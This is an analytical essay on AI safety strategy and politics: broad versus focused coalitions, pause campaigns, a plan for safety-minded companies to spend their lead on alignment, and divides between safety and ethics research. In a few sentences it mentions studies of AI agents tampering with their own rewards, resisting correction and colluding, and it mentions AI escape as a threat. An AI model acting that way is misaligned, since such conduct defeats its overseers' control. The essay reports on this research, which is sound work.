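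Leicht accepts that a very broad alliance can stop a bad law, as one did in 2025 when the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. Amba Kak, who was part of that alliance and jointly runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, saw the same asymmetry. "It’s easy for all of us to agree on what we don’t want," she says in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium’s Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, but she calls what they do want the harder question.

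Leicht expects a broad coalition to drop catastrophic risk during bargaining, whereas McCoy expects Congress to ignore the risk if there is no coalition. McCoy told Transformer that Leicht's position was "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" of the AI safety community, and said that if its members won't engage in politics, the law will leave out their concerns. The same article argues that years of working behind closed doors have already hurt the community by leaving the politics to industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few radicalised individuals. Leicht and McCoy could both be right, in which case the worried minority would have to choose between a small share of an agreement and no share.

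Shakeel Hashim reaches roughly this conclusion in his Transformer piece on AI populism. He thinks it optimistic, if not naive, to expect strong rules from technocrats in the current political climate, and suspects that populism may be the only way to get people to listen to concerns about existential risk. One of his readers added that Sanders's talk of electricity bills and the environment makes his warnings about extinction believable, because nobody suspects him of advertising for the technology companies. On this view, the causes that Leicht sees as rivals to the central concern make people more willing to trust those who raise it.

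### Manufactured crowds and damaged experts

Leicht also fears for two things AI safety already has, genuine public sympathy and credible experts.

Leicht argues that politicians care about a movement of 5,000 people mainly as a sign of what many more voters feel, not for its own votes. If donors recruited and organised those people, the movement is worthless as a sign, and opponents can accuse it of astroturfing, or passing off organised support as spontaneous. He says officials in the Trump administration were already tracking safety groups' funding and dismissing much of the advice they could link to the big safety donors. Once they find one manufactured campaign, they may also discount letters from people who would have written anyway.

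Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, had a different problem, according to Da Rui and Fournes. She told their conference in Brussels that she agreed with them but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes think politicians look for numbers and commitment in a movement and don't much mind if the letters are clumsy. PauseAI says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023 across more than fifteen countries, and that its 300-person protest in London was the largest ever about AI safety. With spending that low, it would be hard to accuse PauseAI of buying a crowd. But the post also asks AI safety donors for more money, and the accusation will be easier to make if they give generously.

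The damage to experts would come through association. Most people know little about the case for AI safety, so a protest on the news may be the first they hear of it. Opponents can then blame a cautious research group for what the most extreme protester said. Researchers who study protest use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's extremists raise or lower support for its moderates. Leicht interprets the research as showing that radicals can help as long as the public sees the moderates as clearly separate. He doubts that the public would see them that way in AI, where protesters and policy groups might share donors. In his 2026 essay, he adds that the pause campaign has no moderates to help, because centrist Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the whole idea within hours of the data-centre bill instead of proposing a milder version.

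Protesters can also embarrass experts just by arguing badly. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that local campaigns against data centres tend to focus on water use, and agrees with safety advocates who think the water problem is greatly exaggerated. *Sanders’s Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* warns that supporting the moratorium could tie AI safety to weak environmental arguments. Researchers whose influence depends on accuracy have good reason not to appear alongside protesters who make inaccurate claims.

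The opposing case starts with the defeat of a moderate proposal, California's Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. The bill covered only very large or expensive models. It would have required their developers to publish safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. The leading AI companies fought it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* (2026) concludes that moderation earns no concessions, and that a movement has to make stronger measures thinkable first. The essay also argues that fears of backfire are overrated, since protest without violence or destruction is roughly neutral at worst.

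The veto shows that moderation can fail, but it doesn't show that a more radical demand would have done better. Leicht thinks the quiet approach is working. He says work on transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection is "going pretty well", and he wants a market in independent assessment of AI companies next. Narrow laws would follow once the assessors had found out what was missing.

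### One constituency at a time

Leicht still wants public pressure, provided it comes from many small groups, each with its own constituency and issue. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress on laws against sexual abuse images of children. Unions could campaign about work and artists about copyright. A group with one issue is harder to capture, and its mistakes don't embarrass safety researchers, because people don't think of it as a safety group. The groups can still support safety measures case by case.

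This is arguably a broad coalition too, but the differences lie between organisations instead of within one. It also leaves open what happens when the groups' interests conflict, as they did in a case Leicht describes in *The Flood* (2026). Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had presented a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened the federal office that tests AI models. In return, the industry would have got federal preemption, meaning many state laws on AI development would no longer apply.

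Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to school shootings and, according to Leicht, did not address the draft's merits for safety. He attributes the groups' opposition partly to the alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium. Its members included unions, child-safety groups and right-wing populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in exchange for rules about catastrophic risk, so their safety partners could not easily do so either.

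Leicht admits that he liked the draft, that it probably wouldn't have passed, and that the groups had a respectable reason to wait because they expected a better offer later. They may have rejected it on its merits. The episode therefore only suggests that, in a broad coalition, allies who help block a bad law may also stop the others accepting a decent one. Leicht's 2026 remedy is a wider variety of safety organisations, so that a politician who wants to trade preemption for safety can find at least one willing to talk.

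### Fewer causes, with allies in both parties

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a narrower argument for focus. It gives the example of an astronomer who announces that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035, then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. People would reasonably wonder how seriously she took the asteroid.

The essay divides politics into two kinds. "Load-bearing" politics is whatever the movement's aim requires, such as licensing AI developers. Safety advocates who want treaties and controls on computing power can't avoid it. "Hobby politics" is everything else, including one's views on immigration, feminism or the Middle East. Each hobby opinion annoys some people who might otherwise have listened, which hurts the whole movement.

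The essay uses climate change as a warning. Campaigners had a message for everyone, about saving the planet for our children, but the issue still became partisan in the United States. Fossil-fuel companies spent decades and a great deal of money portraying it as a left-wing hobby. The left also already liked the solutions, such as regulation and international agreements. Activists then took positions on other causes, which confirmed sceptical Republicans' suspicion that climate policy was part of a package they disliked. The essay therefore proposes that AI safety organisations stay nonpartisan, that people say less about their other causes the more public their role is, and that the movement deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

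So the essay argues for a coalition with fewer causes and more kinds of people. A Republican who opposes abortion and a Democrat who supports it would both be welcome, as long as neither brought it up. In this respect the essay is closer to the campaign around Yudkowsky and Soares's book than to Leicht.

The climate analogy supports only part of the advice. The essay attributes polarisation to three causes, and two of them, industry money and the left's existing tastes, would have remained even if activists had kept quiet about everything except climate. One commenter called the history oversimplified. He pointed out that prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, split about evenly on climate action, and suggested that AI safety is more likely to divide nationalists from internationalists.

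Other commenters questioned the search for allies in both parties. One argued that the left had been right about AI for years, and that safety-minded people who kept their distance from the left ended up working for the AI companies. A second replied that much of the left considers AI a scam that doesn't work, and so doesn't see it as dangerous. An alliance, in this commenter's view, would join people who disagree about whether AI will transform anything. The first answered that the left holds a wide range of views, and quoted two left-wing writers on the possible end of humanity. A third thought those writers were mainly complaining about culture and had added the apocalypse for effect.

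The disagreement about whether AI works matters more for some measures than for others. Someone who thinks AI is a scam can vote to stop a data centre, but she has no reason to fund a government office that tests models for dangerous abilities. *The Left Should Start Taking AI Capabilities Seriously*, by a writer who covers AI from the left, tries to narrow this disagreement. It asks left-wing organisers to accept that AI has dangerous capabilities, even if they don't accept the risk of extinction, and argues that safety advocates underrate the organised left as a partner.

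A later commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* raises a more basic problem. He expects AI to kill everyone, most likely by first making a few people so powerful that they become dictators. He therefore thinks the aim requires opposing concentrated wealth and power, and that rules confining AI to a few trusted companies make things worse. Somebody who expects a single badly designed system to escape would consider his politics a separate cause. The essay's distinction between the central aim and a second cause is useful, but people can apply it only after they agree on how the catastrophe would happen, and many of them don't.

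### Words that hide a disagreement

Supporters of a focused coalition fear that a broader one would be a conflationary alliance, which depends on people using the same word for different things. AI researcher Andrew Critch defines the term in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Between 2008 and 2018, he had long conversations with about thirty people about what they meant by "consciousness". He recalls seventeen different answers, including introspection, a sense of purpose, being awake, and knowing where one's limbs are. Nearly all of them considered consciousness valuable, and most were surprised to hear what others meant by it.

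He took few notes and reported the answers from memory, which readers criticised, but the idea doesn't depend on the exact count. Everyone can agree that "consciousness matters" because each person means something different by it, so the alliance grows with the number of meanings. The alliance also has to avoid defining the word, because its members would then discover that they wanted to protect different things. This can happen without anyone planning it, since groups that avoid the question last longer.

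Critch mentions "safety" and "alignment" as other words that might work this way, but does not argue the point. "Safety" seems likely to. It can mean that people keep control of superintelligent machines, that chatbots don't harm teenagers, or that a company protects its customers' data. People with any of these concerns could support a bill to make AI "safe", as the data-centre moratorium promised, and its drafters gained support by leaving the word undefined. When an official has to define it, the largest group will probably get its meaning, and the others will have spent years working for a law that does little for them.

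In Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreement, people know that their reasons differ but agree on a specific act, whereas people in Critch's alliance believe they agree and may not. A protest in London came closer to Sunstein's model, at least in its speeches. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Fournes told the marchers outside Google DeepMind that they did not agree on everything and had different concerns, from safety and labour to art, but had all concluded that AI companies should slow down. Even so, they could mean different things by "slow down". An illustrator might want the companies to stop copying her work, while Fournes wants them to stop training more powerful models. Organisers can find out what each group means by asking what would satisfy it.

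Some people in AI safety have a further objection to winning support by talking about other harms. They believe that only drastic measures would help much, such as an international pause or a ban on private individuals owning more than a handful of AI chips, and that no politician will defend such measures without understanding why they are necessary. In their view, too few people understand the danger, and talking about other harms takes up the time needed to explain it. This argument makes sense for drastic measures, but much less for incident reporting or audits, which people can support without believing that AI could cause extinction.

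### A worked trade-off

Suppose, using invented figures, that a focused coalition has a 10% chance of passing a measure whose value we set at 1. A broad coalition has a 40% chance of passing something, but its members weaken the measure until only a fraction *v* of its value is left. The focused coalition's expected value is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, and the broad coalition's is 0.40 × *v*. The broad coalition does better only if more than a quarter of the measure's value survives.

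Many measures would easily meet that threshold, including an incident-reporting law with half of its provisions removed. But Leicht argues that *v* can be negative for a pause. If *v* is −0.5 for a pause in one country, the broad coalition's expected value is 0.40 × −0.5 = −0.20, and recruiting more allies lowers it further by raising the chance of success.

The focused coalition's 10% chance of success might also be too low, if it can try again after a failure. Two independent attempts give it a 19% chance of at least one success. If the broad coalition's weak law would satisfy the public and end the debate, *v* has to be above 0.19 ÷ 0.40, or nearly half, for the broad coalition to do better.

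On the other hand, the focused coalition's chance may be lower than 10%, because some of the people it leaves out may become opponents. A computer scientist who might otherwise have stayed quiet could testify against the bill and persuade senators after the organisers turn her away for thinking the risk is negligible. If people like her cut the focused coalition's chance to 5%, the broad coalition is the better choice if its measure keeps more than an eighth of the value. But a broad coalition can also make enemies, including people who think its measure is a sham.

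We would need to answer three factual questions to put real figures into this calculation. Does exclusion make people less willing to cooperate, or even turn them into opponents? Do broad coalitions achieve more, once we allow for what they give up? Can talks with people who think the risk is negligible produce agreement on a measure, so that they can join without weakening it?

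## The dispute over relying on a few safety-minded companies

By November 2026, the American and Chinese governments had both refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A handful of companies could still agree among themselves to slow it down. That autumn, several people who all take the risk of extinction seriously disagreed about whether the most worried companies should stay in the race, so that they are ahead when it matters, or stop and try to get everyone else to stop too.

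### A lead to spend on safety

The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument on 31 October. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) sorts the options into two plans. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. People would use it to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), on raising human intelligence, or on making the pause indefinite.

Plan C is for a world that fails to get a global pause. If the leading companies are worried enough about alignment, they pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that isn't worried enough. They "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release what they hope is an aligned superintelligence just before the others catch up. By waiting until the last moment, they can do the research with AI on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander calls this plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of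 a better one if nobody can get a global pause in time.

Even Plan C works better with more members. Suppose company B is one month behind company A, C is two months behind, and D is six. If A pauses alone, it has one month before B catches up. If B joins, they have two months, and if C joins as well, they have six. Leaving out company C because its managers think extinction is far-fetched would therefore shorten the possible pause by four months.

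Plan A needs public awareness, educated politicians and technology to verify a treaty. Plan C needs safety-minded companies to be as far ahead as possible, with good alignment teams and the will to use up their lead when the time comes. Alexander says the AI safety community thought Plan A's chances were slim until about 2023, then rightly put more effort into it after ChatGPT made the public pay attention to AI. He now thinks this shift has gone too far, and that people are giving up Plan C for at most a tiny increase in Plan A's chances.

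He calls the position he opposes SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As he defines it, worried companies must stop, their worried employees must quit, even from alignment jobs, and worried countries must ban or heavily restrict AI. All must do so even if their rivals keep going, and SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race continues.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is roughly what SURA asks of an employee. Sharma and Monalisa point out in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that current Anthropic researchers publicly echoed some of his concerns. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, so his departure probably did Plan C little harm. An alignment researcher's resignation would be harder to judge.

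Zvi Mowshowitz replied on thezvi on 2 November. He agrees with what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that people who are this uncertain should support Plan A and prepare for Plan C. But he denies that the community has reached a consensus for SURA, and says its full version is rare. He expects reasonable versions of it to help Plan A, and arguably Plan C too. He also rejects the excuse that somebody else will build the dangerous thing anyway. He is not confident in Plan C, because the companies might solve alignment and still have no good plan for the resulting AI, and he thinks their work is currently too poor to carry out Plan C.

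### Large coalitions and small ones

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more general objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026). He argues that AI thinkers around San Francisco have shifted from being "large-coalition" to being "small-coalition". Judging by his examples, large-coalition thinkers look for conduct that would work if everyone adopted it, while small-coalition thinkers try to help the right people win.

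He compares Alexander's careful essay with a belligerent post by an American technology entrepreneur, and says both offer basically the same plan, which is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it quickly, before the bad guys do. The comparison is a bit unfair, because Plan C requires the companies to stop just when their lead is most valuable. But outsiders would have to trust them to do so.

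Buterin's principle is to treat other people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He credits Alexander's essays of the 2010s with teaching him this. In one of them, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin writes that if most conflicts are between two sides that each have good reason to think they are right, forcing your own idea of justice on others starts to look like selfishness.

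Plan C does badly on this test. A Chinese developer could sincerely believe that it is the responsible one and its American rivals are reckless. By Plan C's reasoning, that developer should race too.

Buterin also says he sympathizes with open-weight developers "in China and elsewhere", who publish their models' parameters so that anyone can run the models. He finds it hard to take seriously the insult "distillation attackers", which is aimed at developers who train a model on a stronger model's outputs. Elsewhere in the post, he says that anyone who expects AI to be only as important as the industrial revolution will naturally want all of humanity to share it, rather than leave it to a small group in one country. Under Plan C, most of these developers are only competitors whose progress sets the deadline.

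*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he does favour win-win bargaining. His first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a mutual pause. His second is for the most safety-minded companies to arrange one among themselves, though he accepts that they might fail. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think the next step is to press the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

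Pace offers different analogies. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia plans to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's.

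The choice between these analogies depends mostly on how likely the safer company is to cause the catastrophe itself. Ukraine's army isn't likely to destroy Ukraine by winning, but a well-meaning company's superintelligence might kill everyone. In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, Alexander gave a really good version of Plan C a better than 90% chance of working (thezvi reproduces the exchange). He explained that he puts the overall chance of AI catastrophe at 25%, and a little less than half that in a world with such a good plan. Habryka called it "extremely wild" to expect to solve alignment with a lead of 6–12 months. Somebody who shares Alexander's estimate can reasonably prefer his analogies, while somebody who shares Habryka's doubts will prefer Pace's. Buterin's objection would apply to a small group even if its plan were likely to work.

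### What each company does if the other stops

Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains why companies that say they want to slow down keep going. If one holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to slow down first. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

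A table of invented values shows what one company gets from each outcome.

| | The other company stops | The other company continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This company stops | 10 | 0 |
| This company continues | 8 | 4 |

If this company is sure that the other will stop, it should stop too, because 10 is more than 8. If it is sure that the other will continue, it should continue. When it isn't sure, it should stop only if it thinks the chance of the other stopping is more than two in three. (With probability *p*, stopping is worth 10*p* and continuing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), and the two are equal at *p* = 2/3.)

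Now suppose the managers think extinction risk is negligible. They would see no downside to being the only company that continues, so the payoff for that might rise from 8 to 12. Continuing is now the better choice whatever the other company does, so no evidence about its rival will persuade this company to stop. It would need a law or some other penalty. This is the best argument for a small group, because companies can reach an agreement by reassuring each other only if they fear the race. States may be more like the companies that fear it. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, a wide agreement is less hopeless than it seems from the companies' incentives alone.

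Being two-thirds sure takes a lot of evidence. Each company would want to know that the other had stopped its large training runs and wasn't using spare chips for a secret one. They would also have to agree on what counts as stopping, since a company can halt its biggest run while its researchers continue smaller experiments that make the next run better. Independent inspectors working inside each company could check much of this.

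The marchers in San Francisco instead asked companies for promises, each conditional on all the others. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already informally agreed to something like this, according to *Open Thread 424* (2026) in Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its policy stopped short of an explicit commitment. Alexander thought the request was reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that protests would mainly raise awareness. A company risks little by making such a promise, because any other company can prevent it from taking effect. Plan C avoids that veto by excluding the holdouts.

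### Pausing first and seeing who follows

AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks one company can pause first without surrendering. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) says Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause and admitted this deep into his post. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to pause. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition, and can adapt it later as others join.

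Irving also disputes the game-theoretic claim that a company will more readily promise to pause if others do than pause unilaterally. To keep that promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and intentions, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. The same problem arises in his own plan when the paused company has to decide whether any others have followed. A fixed end date would help, because the company could then resume by default.

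A company also needs much less confidence in its rival to try a short pause than to pause permanently. Suppose each company gets 4 if both race. If the first company tries a short pause, it gets 3.5 if the other keeps racing, and both get 10 if the other follows. The trial is then worth making if the other company has more than a one in thirteen chance of following. The chance may be lower than that if the rival is the sceptical company from the second example, which gains by carrying on alone.

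Companies have already tried limited pauses. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in August 2026 because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. According to Rodriguez, it later released Astra even though outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and related work, that more than 100 other employees were following, and that smaller-scale research continued.

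This looks a lot like the first half of Irving's plan. But Amodei tied the length of the delay to Anthropic's own progress on security, so the delay wasn't designed to test whether rivals would follow. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. That was a proposal rather than a pause, and a few hours is far too soon to judge whether restraint has spread. Amodei himself says only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

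Amodei does claim that good conduct spreads in other ways. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this, but objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also induces others to race by racing itself, and that it could set the same example from second place. Amodei's evidence also concerns practices that help with hiring, and a company that copies one of those gives up much less than a company that stops training.

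### People outside the group

A few companies that share a fear of AI risk can coordinate more easily than the whole world can. But the people outside the group haven't consented to its plan, and they may respond by racing. This argument is untested because no group of leading AI companies has yet paused together.

The argument is plausible for rival developers. If a company hears that its competitors intend to release a superintelligence just before it catches up, it has a reason to hurry or to hide how close it is. Hurrying would shorten the group's lead, and secrecy would make that lead harder to measure. Experiments on how people behave when others exclude them are only indirect evidence here, because companies also answer to investors and governments.

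Wanting to race doesn't guarantee catching up, though. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs, published techniques and sometimes stolen secrets, so they would have less to learn from if American companies held their models back for longer. Limiting American companies' computing power would use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it. These estimates assume a slowdown across American AI, so they don't cover a pact between two companies.

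The public hasn't consented either. Sharma and Monalisa ask why the decision to pause should depend on firms that stand to gain from moving first. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such powerful AI at all. Amodei has said he is open to some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments. That would answer part of the objection but still leave out China.

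Some people in AI safety worry that involving the public would make things worse. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) that some of the people around her treat the public like "a kind of wild and crazy god" that one might awaken. She thinks involving the public is not very dangerous, and that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation.

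A sceptic may see the small group itself as the main danger. The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, calls concentration of power the greatest risk. He wants many competing AI systems, including open-weight ones, that people can use to check each other. A plan to put the strongest AI in the hands of the two or three most worried companies would therefore alarm him, however good their intentions were. Asked what would change his mind, he said he would have to believe that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. The companies in Plan C already believe this, but they would be asking people like Naam to accept their lead without having convinced them of that risk.

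## The case for a research field open to different reasons for concern

Researchers also have to choose whom to work with. In March 2023 an open letter started a public quarrel between people in AI safety, who mostly worry about loss of control, and people in AI ethics, who mostly worry about present harms, although both sides wanted several of the same things.

### The pause letter and the reply

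In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had issued the 2015 letter on research priorities, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which more than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check that developers followed them.

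The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors objected on 31 March in a statement on the website of the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group concerned with AI ethics. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and named three: companies exploit workers and take other people's data to build their products, machine-made media spread prejudice and pollute public information, and power is collecting in a few hands. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also complained that it wasn't clear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

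The charge is a little unfair when it comes to AI-generated media, because the signatories worried about propaganda and asked for watermarks. But they didn't mention exploited workers or stolen data.

| Request | Pause letter | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels for machine-made media | Yes | Yes |
| Developers answer for harm | Yes, through legal liability | Yes, for whatever their systems produce |
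| Outside scrutiny | Audits and certification | Published training data and model designs |
| A six-month pause | Yes | Not requested |
| Tracking of large computing resources | Yes | Not requested |
| An end to exploitative labour practices | Not requested | Yes |
| A say for the people most affected | Not requested | Yes |

Both sides also agreed that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make these decisions. Bender and her colleagues added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money shouldn't make them either.

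With this much overlap, the two groups could in principle have written a joint letter about labels and liability. But Bender and her colleagues thought the other group's reasons did damage. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do, encourages people to trust the outputs, and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. Sunstein's kind of agreement lets allies keep their own reasons, but it is much harder to reach when one ally thinks publicising the other's reasons is itself harmful.

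### What counts as safety research

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue against defining AI safety as the study of existential risk. They say this narrow definition may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt the extinction risk to resist safety measures.

To find out what the field does, they searched two large academic databases on 1 November 2023. The search combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with terms for a stage of a system's life, such as design or deployment. It returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, then screened everything by hand and kept 383.

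They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where errors or unusual cases in a system's data make it unreliable. The second most common was a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing why a system made a decision. The rarest, undesirable behaviour, covers AI agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and includes the few papers directly about existential risk.

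So plenty of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, and anyone who thinks the whole field is about extinction is wrong. But the claim that the public is being misled also requires that people think this, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh didn't survey the public. They also didn't interview researchers who had left or stayed away, or test whether talk of extinction turns people against safety measures. The claims about exclusion and resistance therefore remain conjectures, though reasonable ones.

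The quarrel over the pause letter is at best weak evidence of resistance, because Bender and her colleagues wanted some of the letter's measures even though they rejected its framing. Trippenbach and colleagues say that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, but people who ignore a campaign don't necessarily oppose it.

The search terms also affect the result. Statisticians have long called methods "robust" without thinking about AI safety, so a search for that word will find a lot of ordinary engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did remove papers that gave no safety motive. But they left out forums such as LessWrong and most papers that weren't peer reviewed, and people who study existential risk publish a great deal in both. A wider search would probably have found a larger share of work on extinction. They acknowledge both omissions.

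They want people to see AI safety as a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer. They say they don't want to diminish work on existential risk, and they expect a wider field to attract more funding and bring new perspectives to that risk too.

### Who writes papers with whom

If AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together, they should rarely write papers together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from more than 102,000 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper safety, ethics or mixed according to its keywords, and labelled authors according to their papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set, linking any two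 who had written together.

Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Here it is the share of co-authorship links that join two members of the same community, which was 83.1%. If the same researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to community, the share would have been only about half. For safety researchers alone it was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. These percentages are lower than the overall share because a link between the communities is counted in both communities' figures but only once in the total.

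This arithmetic works only with two groups, yet 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left these people out of the homophily figure or to have assigned each to a side. Either way, the figure is little help in understanding the half of the network most likely to connect the two communities.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, accounted for 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% for 88.1%. (The abstract attributes the links to 5% of papers, but the results count authors.) They conclude that the connection between the fields depends on a handful of people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figures were still 52.9% for the top 1% and 86.4% for the top 5%. The concentration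 comes mostly from a few people with many co-authors, and would exist even if the fields weren't divided.

There is better evidence of a gap in how many safety and ethics researchers can reach each other at all. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if researchers were labelled at random. Even this gap is modest, since the same chains connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. By that measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

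These numbers don't show why people work apart. A sociologist who studies hiring software and an engineer who trains robots might never write a paper together even if they admired each other's work. Roytburg and Miller blame social and institutional barriers more than intellectual ones, because the two fields' topics overlap so much. That may be right, but a co-author network doesn't include invitations people declined or papers reviewers rejected, so it can't distinguish researchers who have never met from those who refuse to speak to each other.

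The same figure for neighbouring fields that are not in dispute, such as computer vision and language processing, would be a useful comparison. If researchers there also formed about four-fifths of their links within their own field, the 83.1% would look like ordinary specialisation. Direct evidence of exclusion would be, for example, reviewers marking a paper down because its introduction mentioned extinction, or because it didn't. The labels also describe what people write about, not what they believe. Someone who studies biased algorithms may privately think extinction is quite likely, so the network can't show whether people who hold the negligible-risk view are excluded.

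### The same problems for different reasons

Researchers with different worries often study the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from 35 research groups and individual authors. Both sets deal with opaque systems, misleading benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use. Many of the same tools could serve both ethics researchers, who often want explanations that people can use to challenge an automated decision, and safety researchers, who want to look inside a system to monitor and control it.

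Groups with different concerns also need to know about each other's safeguards, because one group's safeguard can harm the people another group is trying to protect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a warning by Weidinger and colleagues that methods for making language models less toxic have biased them against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that making a system both robust and private is harder than making it only one of the two. This is probably the best practical argument for an open field, because people can accept it without changing their minds about extinction.

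Some subjects still appear almost entirely in one group of papers. The ethics papers cover facial recognition, the management of workers by algorithm, and people's ability to appeal against automated decisions, while the safety papers cover reward tampering and collusion between AI agents.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then asked how the papers treat the other field. Authors can try to discredit the other side, ignore it, mention its concerns alongside their own without really engaging, or work through the disagreement while looking for shared problems, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "critical bridging". A language model scored every paper whose full text was available and put 95.4% in the group that ignores the other side. Of the other 163 papers, 72 mentioned both sets of concerns, 59 attempted bridging and 32 were confrontational. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety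 papers to be confrontational, but this is based on only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but the scores behind the 95.4% can only show that a paper doesn't deal with it. An engineer writing about noisy data may have no reason to bring up the politics of AI ethics. The scoring was also difficult. The two researchers checked 272 papers themselves and agreed with the model only moderately until they had read its explanations and revised some of their own scores.

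### More than two camps

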